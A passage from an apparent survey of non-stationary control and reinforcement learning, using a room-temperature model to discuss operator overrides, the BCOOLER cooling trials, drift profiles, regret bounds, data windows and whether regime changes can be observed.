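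Overrides and a weak actuator can produce the same estimate, but they differ in the individual steps. If the controller commands 5 units of heat, an actuator with b = 0.8 delivers 4 every time. With random overrides, the room receives 5 units in most steps and none in the others, so the temperatures after large commands fall into two groups.

Random overrides do little harm here. A controller based on the estimate of 0.8 will use u = −1.125x, and once the overrides stop, its average reward is −1.05 instead of −1.

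Real operators don't choose their moments at random. They tend to step in when the plant is in a dangerous or uncomfortable state, and then the error moves to a different coefficient. Let the controller use u = −0.9x + e, where e is its random variation, and let operators cut off the input more often when the room is far from its set temperature. The estimate of b is still b times the share of commands that go through, here 0.8. But the estimate of a becomes

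â = 0.9 + 0.9b (P − Q),

where P is the share of steps in which the command goes through and Q is the share of the total squared deviation that falls in those steps. Random overrides make P and Q equal, so the error disappears. If the overridden 20% of steps contain half of the squared deviation, then P = 0.8, Q = 0.5 and â = 1.17.

The regression estimates a = 1.17 because the log shows large deviations persisting despite strong commands to correct them. Those commands never arrived, but the regression treats them as if they had, so it attributes the persistence to the room. A room with a = 1.17 would drift away from its set temperature even without a disturbance, whereas the real room returns to it. A controller designed for the estimated room uses u = −1.46x and overshoots at every correction. After the overrides stop, its average reward is −1.46.

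Suppose instead that operators distrust large commands and block commands according to their size, so that the blocked fifth contains half of the total squared command. If temperatures and commands are roughly normally distributed, the estimate of a is correct, but the estimate of b falls to about 0.5. The resulting rule, u = −1.8x, turns every deviation into one 90% as large on the opposite side of the set temperature, and the average reward without overrides is −5.3. The same number of overrides therefore lowers the average reward by 0.05, 0.46 or 4.3 per step, depending only on when the operators intervene.

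Recording the input that the plant actually received removes all three errors, but it doesn't help if operators act on information missing from the log. An operator who sees a coach party arriving may turn the cooling up just before the heat load rises. The log will record strong cooling followed by a warmer room than expected, and the regression will again underestimate b.

### The DeepMind, Google and Trane cooling trials

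*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two field trials in which many of these changes occurred together. DeepMind and Google ran the trials with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. The work grew out of the cooling of Google's data centres. An AI system began making recommendations there in 2016 and later took direct control, according to DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Commercial buildings are harder in one respect, because their demand for cooling varies more with occupancy.

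One trial was at a plant that cools several buildings on a university campus, and the other was in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both plants used chillers, large refrigeration machines that cool water for circulation through the buildings. Every five minutes the learned controller, BCOOLER, read 50 measurements and chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. It also had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. It retrained each day on the data gathered so far and deliberately explored in 5% of its decisions.

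BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months, in the season between warm and cool weather. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's actions wouldn't affect the other's results. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load and compared the controllers within each group. Their reported results by temperature and load cover 19 July to 1 November 2021.

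BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the rule-based controllers at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the first site as the campus and the second as the mixed-use building. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers before the trials, so BCOOLER would probably save more compared with an average plant. Its advantage was greatest in cool weather and at low load, when the equipment has spare capacity and there are more ways to run it.

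Mineral scale, biological films, dirt and corrosion foul the plants' heat exchangers over months or years, and cleaning restores the chillers' efficiency at once. Temperature sensor readings drift slowly, then jump when a technician recalibrates the sensors. Several times during the live experiment, the engineers also changed the software that turned BCOOLER's decisions into commands for the equipment. In the table's terms, fouling and cleaning alter the transition, drift and recalibration alter the observation, and the software changes alter the executed action.

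Sensor errors could become part of what BCOOLER learned. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply, where the limit was 45 °F. BCOOLER learned to request 47 °F from the chiller, which produced 45 °F in the main supply. If a technician had then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same request would have produced water at 47 °F, above the limit. Daily retraining would not necessarily have fixed this quickly, because after 60 days of operation one new day makes up less than 2% of the training data. However, the network might also have detected that the two sensors now agreed.

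The trials also included regime switching. Some chiller plants can operate in a free cooling mode, in which cold outdoor air provides the cooling and the compressors stay off. The available actions and constraints in this mode differ from those in mechanical cooling. BCOOLER always produced settings for both modes, and the plant ignored the irrelevant ones. The switch has a hybrid driver because the weather determines when free cooling is possible and BCOOLER could help decide when to use it.

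People responded to BCOOLER throughout. When Luo and colleagues compared its decisions with those of the rules, they found that BCOOLER's constraints forbade useful actions that the rules were taking, so they worked with Trane to relax those constraints. Either team could switch BCOOLER off if its recommendations looked wrong. The plant also returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by too much or found no permissible action, much like the fallback at the ETA Research Factory, and someone at Trane then had to switch BCOOLER back on. If these interruptions came mostly in difficult hours, BCOOLER's remaining hours would have been easier than average, and grouping by temperature and load would correct for only part of that difference.

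BCOOLER's measured savings grew during one of the trials. Luo and colleagues suggest that it learned from more data, that software fixes helped, or that autumn weather left more room for improvement, but they could not separate these explanations. The usual way to do so is an ablation, which removes one component of a system and measures how much worse the rest performs. Luo and colleagues report no ablations, and give the changing plant as the main reason. Each reduced version would have had to run beside the full system long enough to meet a similar range of conditions, and the trials were too short.

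Alternating days between controllers is a good design for passive change, because weather, gradual fouling and a cleaning halfway through affect both controllers about equally. It is much weaker for active change, because the controllers share equipment. BCOOLER often ran the cooling towers harder to reduce the load on the chillers. If this wore the towers out faster, the rule-based controller would run on the same worn towers the next day. The comparison would then hide most of the harm, even with two hours of data discarded after each handover, because the wear would last for months.

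The 2026 survey still describes the trials as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Trane's later deployments come from a different line of work. In January 2025, it bought the building-control company BrainBox AI (ACHR News, *Trane Technologies Launches BrainBox AI Lab*). Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS Collaborate to Accelerate Energy Efficiency and Building Decarbonization* (2025) reports that BrainBox AI's system cut energy use by nearly 15% at three grocery fulfilment centres, with more than 30 sites to follow. In August 2026, Trane Technologies (2026) announced a controller that plans ahead with a learned forecasting model and saved up to 19% in early tests.

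Phaidra's *Built on operational expertise* traces the company's origins to people who worked on DeepMind's data-centre project. Phaidra reports two years of cooling control at the drug maker Merck's West Point site, with results still improving as the equipment ages and the controller responds to maintenance. The 2021 trials did not run that long. But as with BCOOLER, the improvement is ambiguous, because either better maintenance or better control would produce it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites less favourable field observations, in which learned cooling controllers degraded under non-stationary conditions.

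### Adversarial change

"Adversarial" can refer to a real person who wants the controller to fail, or to a way of planning for bad luck when no such person exists. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use it in the planning sense. Their controller knows the plant's present rules, which they call a snapshot, but not how the rules will change. It does know a limit on how fast they can change:

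W₁(p_t(· | s, a), p_t′(· | s, a)) ≤ L |t − t′|

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the room, raising d by 0.1 raises every possible next temperature by 0.1, so the distance is 0.1. A similar limit applies to the reward.

Suppose the room is at its set temperature with d = 0, the cooling must be off for an hour, and d can change by at most 0.1 per step. A planner that relies on the snapshot predicts no deviation apart from noise. In the worst case, d rises by 0.1 at every step, and the room is 4.8 units too warm after an hour. A planner that prepares for this case would cool the room beforehand, which wastes energy if the heat load doesn't change.

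Lecarpentier and Rachelson's algorithm, RATS, searches a tree of possible futures. It chooses the best action on the controller's turns and the most harmful rules that the limit allows on nature's turns. To keep the search manageable, RATS measures the limit from the present snapshot instead of from one step to the next. The rules in the search can therefore change more between steps than the real ones can, which makes the plan more cautious than the stated limit requires.

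RATS was tested on a small grid with two goals, each across a bridge with holes beside it. The goal on the right was closer and so worth more. Over time, one or both bridges became slippery. RATS always set off to the left, while a planner that relied on the snapshot always went right. The snapshot planner did well when only the left bridge became slippery and badly when only the right one did, whereas RATS's results varied much less. In the worst 5% of runs, RATS beat a planner that was given exactly how the bridges would change, because that planner maximised the average result even if some runs went very badly.

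A single number, set before each run, determined how slippery each bridge would become, whatever the controller did. The controller planned as if an opponent were choosing the changes, although the experiment had no opponent.

A real adversary can do more harm by reacting to the controller than by fixing their changes in advance. Suppose an adversary chooses the signs in the earlier plant, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) ± u(t). If they choose all the signs beforehand and change the sign only once a day, the controller can discover the current sign within a few steps and hold the plant steady until the next day. If they see each action before choosing, they can always pick the sign that makes the deviation worse. The controller's best response is then to do nothing, and the deviation still grows by 20% per step.

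An adversary who fixes the list of changes in advance is a passive driver in Khetarpal and colleagues' sense, and one who reacts to the controller's behaviour is an active driver. The distinction does not depend on intent. A saboteur can cause passive change, and an occupant who turns up the heating because the room is cold causes active change without meaning any harm. A controller that has done well against a recorded list of hostile changes has therefore been tested only against passive change.

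The mathematics of faults and attacks overlaps for the same reason. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) puts both into one set of linear equations. Faults enter through the plant, and attacks enter through the signals that pass between the plant and its controller. The paper divides the changes to those signals into a part that is independent of the plant's data and a part driven by the data. The room's two equations already contain both forms. The sensor bias s does not depend on the temperature, while the shortfall from a weak actuator grows with the command. Neither equation identifies whether the cause was age, carelessness or malice.

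Faults and attacks can be distinguishable even when they share a model. Li and colleagues show that, in their linear setting, the two affect different parts of the combined input and output data. A monitor that examines only the outputs can miss this difference. The distinction matters after a repair, because a new sensor ends a bias caused by ageing, but an adversary may respond to the new sensor with a different change.

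## How does the change unfold over time?

The room's actuator effectiveness b might fall from 1 to 0.5 overnight because a pump fails, or over two years because deposits build up. The same coefficient changes by the same amount in both cases, but the controller should treat its old data differently in each. A description of a change therefore has to include its temporal profile.

### Measuring a change

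*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines the parts of a temporal profile for concept drift, the machine-learning term for change in the distribution of a data stream. The definitions also work for a plant if its generating rules replace the data distribution. They start from a distance D(t, u) between the rules at times t and u. The paper leaves the choice of distance open, but when only b changes, the simplest choice is the difference between its values at t and u.

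The magnitude of a change is the distance between the rules at its start and at its end, and its duration is the time in between. The path length is the sum of the small distances along the way. If b falls steadily from 1 to 0.5, the magnitude and the path length are both 0.5. If a cleaning partway through raises b from 0.7 to 0.9 before it falls to 0.5, the magnitude is still 0.5 but the path length is 0.9. The average rate is the path length divided by the duration. To measure the frequency of change, Webb and colleagues divide time into stable periods, each lasting at least a chosen minimum, and count how many begin within a given interval.

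These measures define the familiar types of change. A change is abrupt if it gets from one stable period to the next within a chosen time limit, and extended if it takes longer. In a gradual change, the rules never move by more than a set amount within a set length of time. An incremental change moves steadily away from the old rules and towards the new ones, so a change that included the cleaning would not be incremental. A recurring change brings back the rules of an earlier stable period, and in a cyclical change several sets of rules return in a fixed order. The types overlap. For example, a steady two-year fall in b is extended, gradual and incremental.

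A cycle can repeat in a fixed order without fixed timing. The heating season returns every year, but it may start in September or in November. An office may open at eight every morning and fill up at a different speed each day, so the controller can use a clock to predict when the heat load will start to rise but not how fast. Of the types of change they describe, Webb and colleagues consider only cycles with some fixed timing to be inherently predictable.

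"Gradual" also has a second meaning. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, use it for a transition in which the old and new rules both occur, unchanged, with the new ones becoming increasingly likely. Webb and colleagues call this probabilistic drift. Souza and colleagues use "incremental" for change that passes through intermediate values. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, report that such confusion is common, with the same term used for several types of change and different terms used for the same type.

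The two meanings can have different consequences for the same controller. Suppose the heat load is 2 and the controller has this value as an input. If b has fallen to 0.75, a controller that uses 0.75 as its estimate of b gets the best possible average reward, −1. If a sticking valve instead delivers the full ordered input in a random half of the steps and half of it in the others, b still averages 0.75, but the same controller overcorrects in some steps and undercorrects in the rest, and its average reward is −1.59.

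### One fall in three profiles

Over 1,000 steps of the room, about three and a half days, b could start at 1 and end at 0.5 in different ways. It could drop in a single jump, ramp down by 0.001 per step over 500 steps, or alternate between 1 and 0.5 every 100 steps.

| | Jump | Ramp | Alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance from the starting value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Duration of each change | 1 step | 500 steps | 1 step |
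| Largest change in one step | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Number of steps at which b changes | 1 | 500 | 9 |
| New stable periods after the first | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Summed variation (path length) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The ramp is by far the least stationary of the three when measured by the number of changes. The alternation is the least stationary when measured by summed variation, and the jump and the ramp are equal. The number of changes in the ramp also depends on how often the controller acts. If it took one step every 50 minutes, the same fall would consist of 50 changes of 0.01, but the summed variation would still be 0.5. Counting stable periods avoids this problem because no value on the ramp lasts long enough to count as one.

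A limit on the rate of change, like the one in Lecarpentier and Rachelson's planner, is useful for the ramp but not for the other two profiles. It would have to allow a change of 0.5 in one step, so the planner would have to prepare for b to halve at any moment. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, make the same objection to rate limits and propose a limit on the total change since training:

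Σ |P_t(s′ | s, a) − P_0(s′ | s, a)| ≤ η for every state s and action a,

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In their example, an agent crossing a frozen lake at first always moves in the direction it chooses. When the ice becomes more slippery, it moves in that direction or in either perpendicular direction, with probability 1/3 each. The total change is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. This limit restricts how far the rules can move from the training conditions, but not how often they move. If the ice switched back and forth every day, η would still be 4/3.

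### Regret bounds

Both the number of changes and the summed variation appear in bounds on dynamic regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with always using the best policy for the current rules. Most of these bounds are for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of K options with unknown average rewards and its choices don't affect any state.

The bound based on the number of changes can be understood from the stationary case. In a stationary bandit problem, regret over T rounds grows like √T when the options can be arbitrarily close in value. Suppose the changes divide the T rounds into L stationary segments of equal length. A learner that starts afresh at each change has regret of about √(T/L) per segment, or L√(T/L) = √(LT) in total.

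Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limited how much rewards can change by using a variation budget V instead of the number of changes. V caps the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in any option's average reward. Within this budget, the averages can move smoothly, in jumps or at varying speed. Besbes and colleagues proved that, with K options and T rounds, no learner can guarantee regret below the order of (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

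The proof constructs a sequence of changes that are just too small to learn in time. It divides the T rounds into batches of m rounds, and in each batch one randomly chosen option has an average reward ε higher than the others. If ε is about 1/√m, the learner cannot reliably identify the better option before the batch ends. It loses about εm = √m per batch, or T/√m in total, so shorter batches increase the loss. But each new batch uses up ε of the budget V, so the T/m batches together use T/m^(3/2), which can be at most V. The shortest batch allowed is m = (T/V)^(2/3), which makes the total loss V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

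With T = 1,000 and V = 1, this gives ten batches of 100 rounds in which the better option has an average reward 0.1 higher. If a learner tried each of two options 50 times, with rewards of 0 or 1, its estimate of the difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.1, as large as the difference itself.

Besbes and colleagues also showed that a learner can come close to this limit by restarting a standard algorithm at intervals of order (T/V)^(2/3). In their simulations with two options and V = 3, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^(2/3).

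For the three profiles, ignoring constants and treating a unit of b as a unit of reward, the two bounds are:

| | Jump | Ramp | Alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary segments L | 2 | 501 | 10 |
| √(LT) | 45 | 708 | 100 |
| V^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 79 | 79 | 165 |

The segment-based bound is lower for the jump and the alternation, and the variation-based bound is lower for the ramp. These values are only illustrative, because V measures changes in expected reward, and the same change in b can affect the reward by very different amounts. If the controller keeps its old rule when b halves, its average reward falls from −1 to −1.25 with no heat load, but to −4.6 with a known load of 2.

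The budget-based bound also applies to drift that never stops. If rewards can move by δ in every round, V is δT and the bound becomes δ^(1/3) T. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024) cites a proof that this rate is the best possible. At this rate, regret grows in proportion to time, so a learner can keep its loss per round small but cannot bring it to zero.

### Learning without knowing the amount of change

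An operator rarely knows L or V in advance. In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, Wei and Luo (2021) aim to achieve the lower of the two bounds without knowing either. Their algorithm, MASTER, runs copies of a standard learner over time spans of different lengths and restarts when either of two tests suggests that the rewards have changed. The guarantee requires a standard learner that already performs well when the rules are nearly constant. It also requires that all changes in the environment be fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover wear that depends on the controller's actions.

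Later work has undermined this result. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, proved that MASTER's tests cannot raise an alarm unless the run lasts at least 1.24 billion rounds, or about 11,800 years at one round every five minutes. They also showed that for any run of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds, the regret bound is higher than the largest possible regret. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, reported an error in the proof that they believe is irreparable. The proof conditions MASTER's random schedule on an event but keeps using the unconditioned probabilities. Separate proofs still support the two rates for bandits, but MASTER's guarantee of achieving them in general reinforcement learning is now unsupported.

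The replacement algorithm, also called DARLING, handles abrupt changes. At regular intervals it spends an episode on random actions and uses the resulting data only to check for changes in the rewards and transitions. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode, N changes and T episodes, its regret is of order √(SAH³NT), apart from logarithmic factors, which matches a lower bound in the same paper. The result requires changes that are far enough apart and a positive chance of visiting the states where they occur. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) makes a similar assumption about spacing for bandits. The random episodes would also be a drawback on a real plant, since the controller would be heating and cooling at random.

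In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis and colleagues point out that neither the abrupt nor the drifting setting is a special case of the other, so a lower bound for one does not carry over to the other. The size of a change matters even when the bound counts only the number of changes. In *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023) give a regret bound with a second term that grows as successive sets of rules become harder to tell apart.

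Regret can grow much more slowly than these rates in a plant like the room. In *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation*, Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026) study a linear plant whose coefficients jump C times. The room is a simple example when d and s are zero and only a and b change. Their controller's regret grows like (C + 1) log T. A bandit learner gets no data about the options it doesn't choose, but this controller can detect many changes during normal operation. As long as its rule is correct, the output contains only noise of known variance, so a rise above that level indicates a change. This advantage depends on a reward that ignores energy use. If the reward also penalises the input, regret can grow like √T even if the plant never changes.

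The result also depends on a dwell-time condition, which requires each regime to last long enough for the controller to detect the change and learn the new coefficients. Suppose b halves during a run of a million steps and the permitted chance of failure is 5%. Even on the most favourable assumption about the noise, the formula of Madhusudanarao and Singh gives a detection window of about 260,000 samples. With one sample every third step, that window lasts more than seven years. The formula has to cover the worst case, so a practical detector might need far less time. But the guarantee doesn't cover a room that alternates every 100 steps or a ramp on which b changes at every step.

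### How much past data to keep

A controller that tracks a changing quantity has to decide how many past readings to use. Suppose the heat load d drifts at a rate of r per step and each step gives an estimate of it with noise of standard deviation σ. The average of the last n estimates describes the load as it was about n/2 steps ago, so it lags by rn/2. Its expected squared error is about

σ²/n + (rn/2)².

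More readings reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives n = (2σ²/r²)^(1/3). For σ = 1 and r = 0.001, the best window is 126 steps, or ten and a half hours, and the typical error is 0.11. The typical error rises to 0.20 with a window of 25 steps because of noise, and to 0.25 with a window of 500 steps because of lag. The same calculation applies to b if the controller orders one unit of heating or cooling at every step.

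If the drift is spread evenly over T steps, r is V/T and the best window is proportional to (T/V)^(2/3). The restart interval of Besbes and colleagues scales with T and V in the same way, because it involves the same trade-off between noisy estimates and outdated ones. The loss for the room is smaller than it would be for a bandit learner, however, because an error e in the heat load adds only e² per step, whereas a bandit's loss is proportional to the error. With the best window, the total loss over a 500-step ramp in the heat load is about 6.

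The best window depends only on the ratio σ/r, so doubling the noise changes it as much as halving the speed of the drift. Bounds stated only in terms of V and T do not show the role of noise. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) analyses how noise and summed variation together determine the best achievable regret.

Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, derive a similar trade-off for learned models of nonlinear plants. Over N episodes, their regret bound is of order

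N √(γ³/p) + γ p^(3/2) P,

where p is the number of recent episodes whose data the controller keeps, P is the variation budget for the dynamics, and γ reflects how hard the dynamics are to learn. Keeping more episodes reduces the first term and increases the second. Iten and colleagues also point out a danger in keeping everything. The model's own estimate of its uncertainty assumes a fixed plant, so it can be small even when old data have made the predictions wrong.

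Iten and colleagues tested learned controllers on a radio-controlled racing car that had to turn and park at a target. At full power, the car parked best by sliding into place, but from the 14th episode the maximum throttle declined, until ordinary parking worked better. After 30 episodes, the controller that periodically emptied its data store could still park, while the one that kept all its data could not. The experiments covered only declining actuator strength, and the researchers leave abrupt shifts and cycles to future work. They also had to tune the amount of data to keep, and suggest choosing it based on the observations instead.

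Other researchers have studied that choice in simpler problems. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) describes a method by Huang and Wang that picks a window by dividing the past into nearly stationary stretches. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) presents a bandit method that adapts to both abrupt and gradual change without needing the speed of change as an input, if the learner it builds on meets certain conditions.

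### Jumps and returning regimes

A window chosen for slow drift works badly after a jump. Suppose people fill the room and d rises from 0 to 2 in one step. With a window of 126 steps, the estimate climbs slowly as new readings replace old ones, and the total extra loss over those 126 steps is about 171. If the controller discards the readings from before the jump, the extra loss is about 9. This assumes the controller knows exactly when the jump happened, and any delay in detecting it adds to the loss.

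Old data can still be useful just after a small jump. If d rises by only 0.5, the old average has a squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1 for a single new reading. The controller needs about four new readings before their average is as good as the old one. It might also be better to ignore a very short change. If a coach party fills the room for half an hour and then leaves, a controller that discarded its data when they arrived will have to learn the ordinary heat load again. Webb and colleagues call such a change a blip, and note that a learner can lose accuracy if it adapts to one and then fails to restore its old model.

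Restarting only after an alarm has the opposite weakness. *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) notes that methods that detect change points cannot adapt to some slowly varying environments. On the ramp, b changes by only 0.001 at a time, so no single change makes the old data useless.

The controller can reuse old data when a regime returns only if it stores each regime's data separately. Suppose again that b alternates every 100 steps and the controller orders one unit of input at each step. An average over the last 200 steps always gives about 0.75, which is wrong in both regimes. Souza and colleagues warn that a long window hides the distinct conditions inside it in this way. A controller that restarts at every change has at most 100 readings, so its squared error is never below 0.01. If it instead recognises each regime and adds to that regime's earlier data,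 it has 500 readings per regime after 1,000 steps and a squared error of 0.002.

Webb and colleagues define a regime as recurring only if its rules are exactly the same as before. A real plant's second winter will rarely meet that standard, because the equipment is a year older. The values stored from the first winter are a good starting point, but the controller still has to correct them for ageing.

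### Speed relative to the plant and the controller

Whether a change is fast depends partly on how quickly the plant responds. The ramp lowers b by less than 0.01 over the room's 47-minute time constant, so at any moment the room behaves almost as if b were constant. A very fast change can also be harmless, because the plant averages it out. With the heating and cooling off, a constant heat load of 1 eventually makes the room 10 units too warm. If the load flips between +1 and −1 at every step, the temperature moves only about half a unit either way.

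The other comparison is with the time the controller needs to adapt. Pettet and colleagues point out that the plant must still be controlled during the delay between detecting a change and finding a good new policy. In the alternating room, each regime lasts a little over eight hours, so a controller that needs two hours of readings can follow the changes, but one that retrains once a day, as BCOOLER did, would train on a mixture of both regimes. Even the 42-hour ramp is effectively a jump for a controller that retrains once a month.

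Adapting too late can be worse than not adapting. Suppose b alternates between 0.5 and 1 every 100 steps with no heat load, and a controller always uses the rule that was correct for the previous regime. It uses u = −0.9x while b is 0.5, which undercorrects slightly, and u = −1.8x while b is 1, which overshoots badly. Its average reward is about −3.2. A controller that always uses u = −0.9x gets −1.13, and a fixed compromise, u = −1.2x, gets −1.10. If each regime lasted a month instead, the 100-step delay would hardly matter, and adapting would be better.

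### Seasons and trends

An engineer needs a long record to distinguish a periodic change from a lasting one. Suppose the room's heat load follows a yearly cycle, rising to 2 in summer and falling to −2 in winter, and the engineer has 60 days of data from spring, when the load is rising fastest. A straight line fits that part of the cycle to within 0.02. With noise of standard deviation 1, the 17,280 readings taken in that time are too few to show that the line is wrong. But extended by six months, the line gives a heat load of 7.1, when the true value will be about −1.

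Less noise would reveal the curve, but not whether it will repeat. An engineer whose record is shorter than one cycle cannot tell a recurring change from a one-time change without other information, such as weather records from earlier years.

Even one complete cycle is not enough to separate a trend from a seasonal pattern of unknown shape, because some seasonal pattern could account for the whole record, including any trend. The engineer can see the trend only once a season repeats, by comparing, for example, this January with the last. A single comparison can still mislead if one of the two winters was unusual.

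## When can the controller or its operators see the change?

A longer record will eventually separate a trend from a season, but some changes don't show up however long the record is. Suppose the room's heating loses half its power in May, when nobody is using it. Until someone turns it on again, the thermometer readings will be the same as if the heating still had full power.

The room can provide an example of each degree of observability, from a fully announced change to an invisible one.

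| Degree of observability | Example in the room | What the controller still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Announced with new values | a technician installs a stronger heat pump and enters b = 1.2 | a new rule |
| Announced without new values | the technician records only that there is a new heat pump | an estimate of b |
| Inferable from data | people fill the room and d rises to 2 | enough readings to notice the change and measure it |
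| Indistinguishable from another change | the thermometer starts to read 2 units too high | another sensor or outside information |
| Dormant | b halves while the heating is off | a reason to use the heating |

If the technician enters b = 1.2, the controller can divide its commands by 1.2 from the next step. If the technician records only the replacement, the controller can discount data from before it, but still has to estimate b. The simulator of Keplinger and colleagues can give either kind of notice. Run and Ding call a regime latent if the controller has to infer it from its own interaction with the plant. They warn against treating success with explicit switches as evidence of success with latent ones.

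Nothing the controller does can reveal an indistinguishable change, because another change would produce the same readings under every input. A dormant change stays hidden only while the controller keeps acting as it does. In Li's minimal example of dormancy, two situations have the same outcome if an agent waits and different outcomes if it acts, so an agent that only ever waits cannot learn that they differ.

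### Observing the state is a different problem

Control engineers usually apply the word "observability" to a system's state, which is observable if the sensor readings and inputs are enough to work it out. *Switching Observers for Linear Systems* (Sakha and Kamalapurkar, 2026) gives the standard test for a linear plant with n state variables, where the state x evolves by a matrix A and the sensors read Cx. The test stacks the matrices C, CA, CA² and so on up to CA^(n−1), and requires the stack to have rank n.

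In the room with the water tank, the thermometer measures only the air, so C is (1, 0), and CA is (0.8, 0.1). The rank is 2, so an engineer who knows the equations can recover the tank's temperature from the air thermometer alone.

The test takes A and C as known and doesn't involve b. The room therefore passes whether b is 1, 0.5 or 0, even when the heating is off and nobody could tell those values apart.

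### Recovering the active regime

De Santis, Di Benedetto and Pola (2008), in *Observability and Detectability of Linear Switching Systems*, ask when the readings reveal the regime. Their plant switches between known linear regimes. Regime i follows ẋ = A_i x + B_i u, with readings y = C_i x and n_i state variables. The operators know every regime's equations but not which regime is active. The plant is "location observable" if, for some choice of input, the readings and the input determine the active regime from some finite time onwards, except at the moments of switching. De Santis and colleagues prove that this is true if and only if

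∀(i, h) ∈ Ĵ, ∃k ∈ ℕ, k < n_i + n_h : C_i A_i^k B_i ≠ C_h A_h^k B_h

Here Ĵ is the set of all pairs of different regimes. For every pair, C A^k B has to differ between the two regimes for at least one k, which can be 0.

These products describe how the readings respond to the input. In a discrete-time plant, C A^k B is the change in the reading k + 1 steps after a one-unit input pulse. *Secure Mode Distinguishability for Switching Systems Subject to Sparse Attacks* (Fiore, De Santis and Di Benedetto, 2017) cites the matching result for discrete time, that almost any input can separate two regimes if and only if C A^k B differs between them for some k.

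The room has A = 0.9 and C = 1. For k = 0, the product is 1 when b = 1 and 0.5 when b = 0.5, so the condition holds. A one-unit pulse of heat raises the next reading by 1 unit with healthy heating and by half a unit with weak heating. The continuous-time condition also holds, because halving the heating power halves B.

The controller or its operators can sometimes identify the regime without being able to recover the state. De Santis and colleagues work through a plant with six regimes, in five of which the readings do not determine the full state. For k = 0, four of the regimes share the product 1. For k = 1, the six products are 1, 2, 0, 3, 4 and 5, which are all different, so the regime can be recovered.

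The theorem guarantees that some input will reveal the change, but the controller may not be using such an input. No plant could meet a stricter condition that every input reveal the change, because a plant at rest with no input gives the same readings in every regime. In the room, if everything except b is known, only a zero input hides the change.

More input values hide the change if other coefficients could have changed too. With a constant input of 0.4, a room with b = 1 and d = −0.4 gives the same readings as one with b = 0.5 and d = −0.2. Ordinary feedback can also hide a change. Under the rule u = −0.9x, a room with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 keeps 45% of each deviation, and so does a room with a = 1.35 and b = 1. Changing the rule to u = −0.5x separates them, because the first room then keeps 65% and the second 85%. *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems*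 (2015) generalises this idea, reporting that under mild assumptions almost any controller that switches between enough different rules makes the plant's regime identifiable.

The theorem also does not account for noise. *Simultaneous Mode, State and Input Set-Valued Observers for Switched Nonlinear Systems* (Khajenejad and Yong, 2021) allows for noise of a known maximum size, but assumes that the true regime stays the same. Its method rules out a regime when the prediction for that regime differs from the reading by more than the noise could explain. The method never rules out the true regime but can fail to rule out a false one.

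Suppose the room's noise is equally likely to take any value between −0.3 and 0.3, and b has fallen to 0.5. A single reading rules out b = 1 with probability 83% when the input is 1, but only 8% when the input is 0.1.

### A thermometer fault that looks like a heat load

Some pairs of changes remain indistinguishable under any input, such as the sensor bias and heat load that a single thermometer could not determine together. Rewriting the room's equation in terms of the readings, with a constant bias s, gives

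y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + d + (1 − a)s + w(t)

After the first biased reading, the bias therefore affects the readings as a heat load of (1 − a)s would. With a = 0.9, a thermometer that reads 2 units too high looks like a heat load of 0.2.

If the controller keeps using u = −0.9y, it holds the room 1.8 units too cold on average, and the true average reward is −4.24. The thermometer readings average 0.2, so a controller that estimates the heat load will add 0.2 units of cooling. The readings then average zero, but the room is 2 units too cold. The reward calculated from the readings improves from −1.04 to −1, while the true reward falls from −4.24 to −5.

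Adding a constant disturbance to the model doesn't solve this. The designer can place the disturbance in the plant or, as *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* does, in the readings. Either way, the controller can bring the reading to its target but can't determine the room's true temperature.

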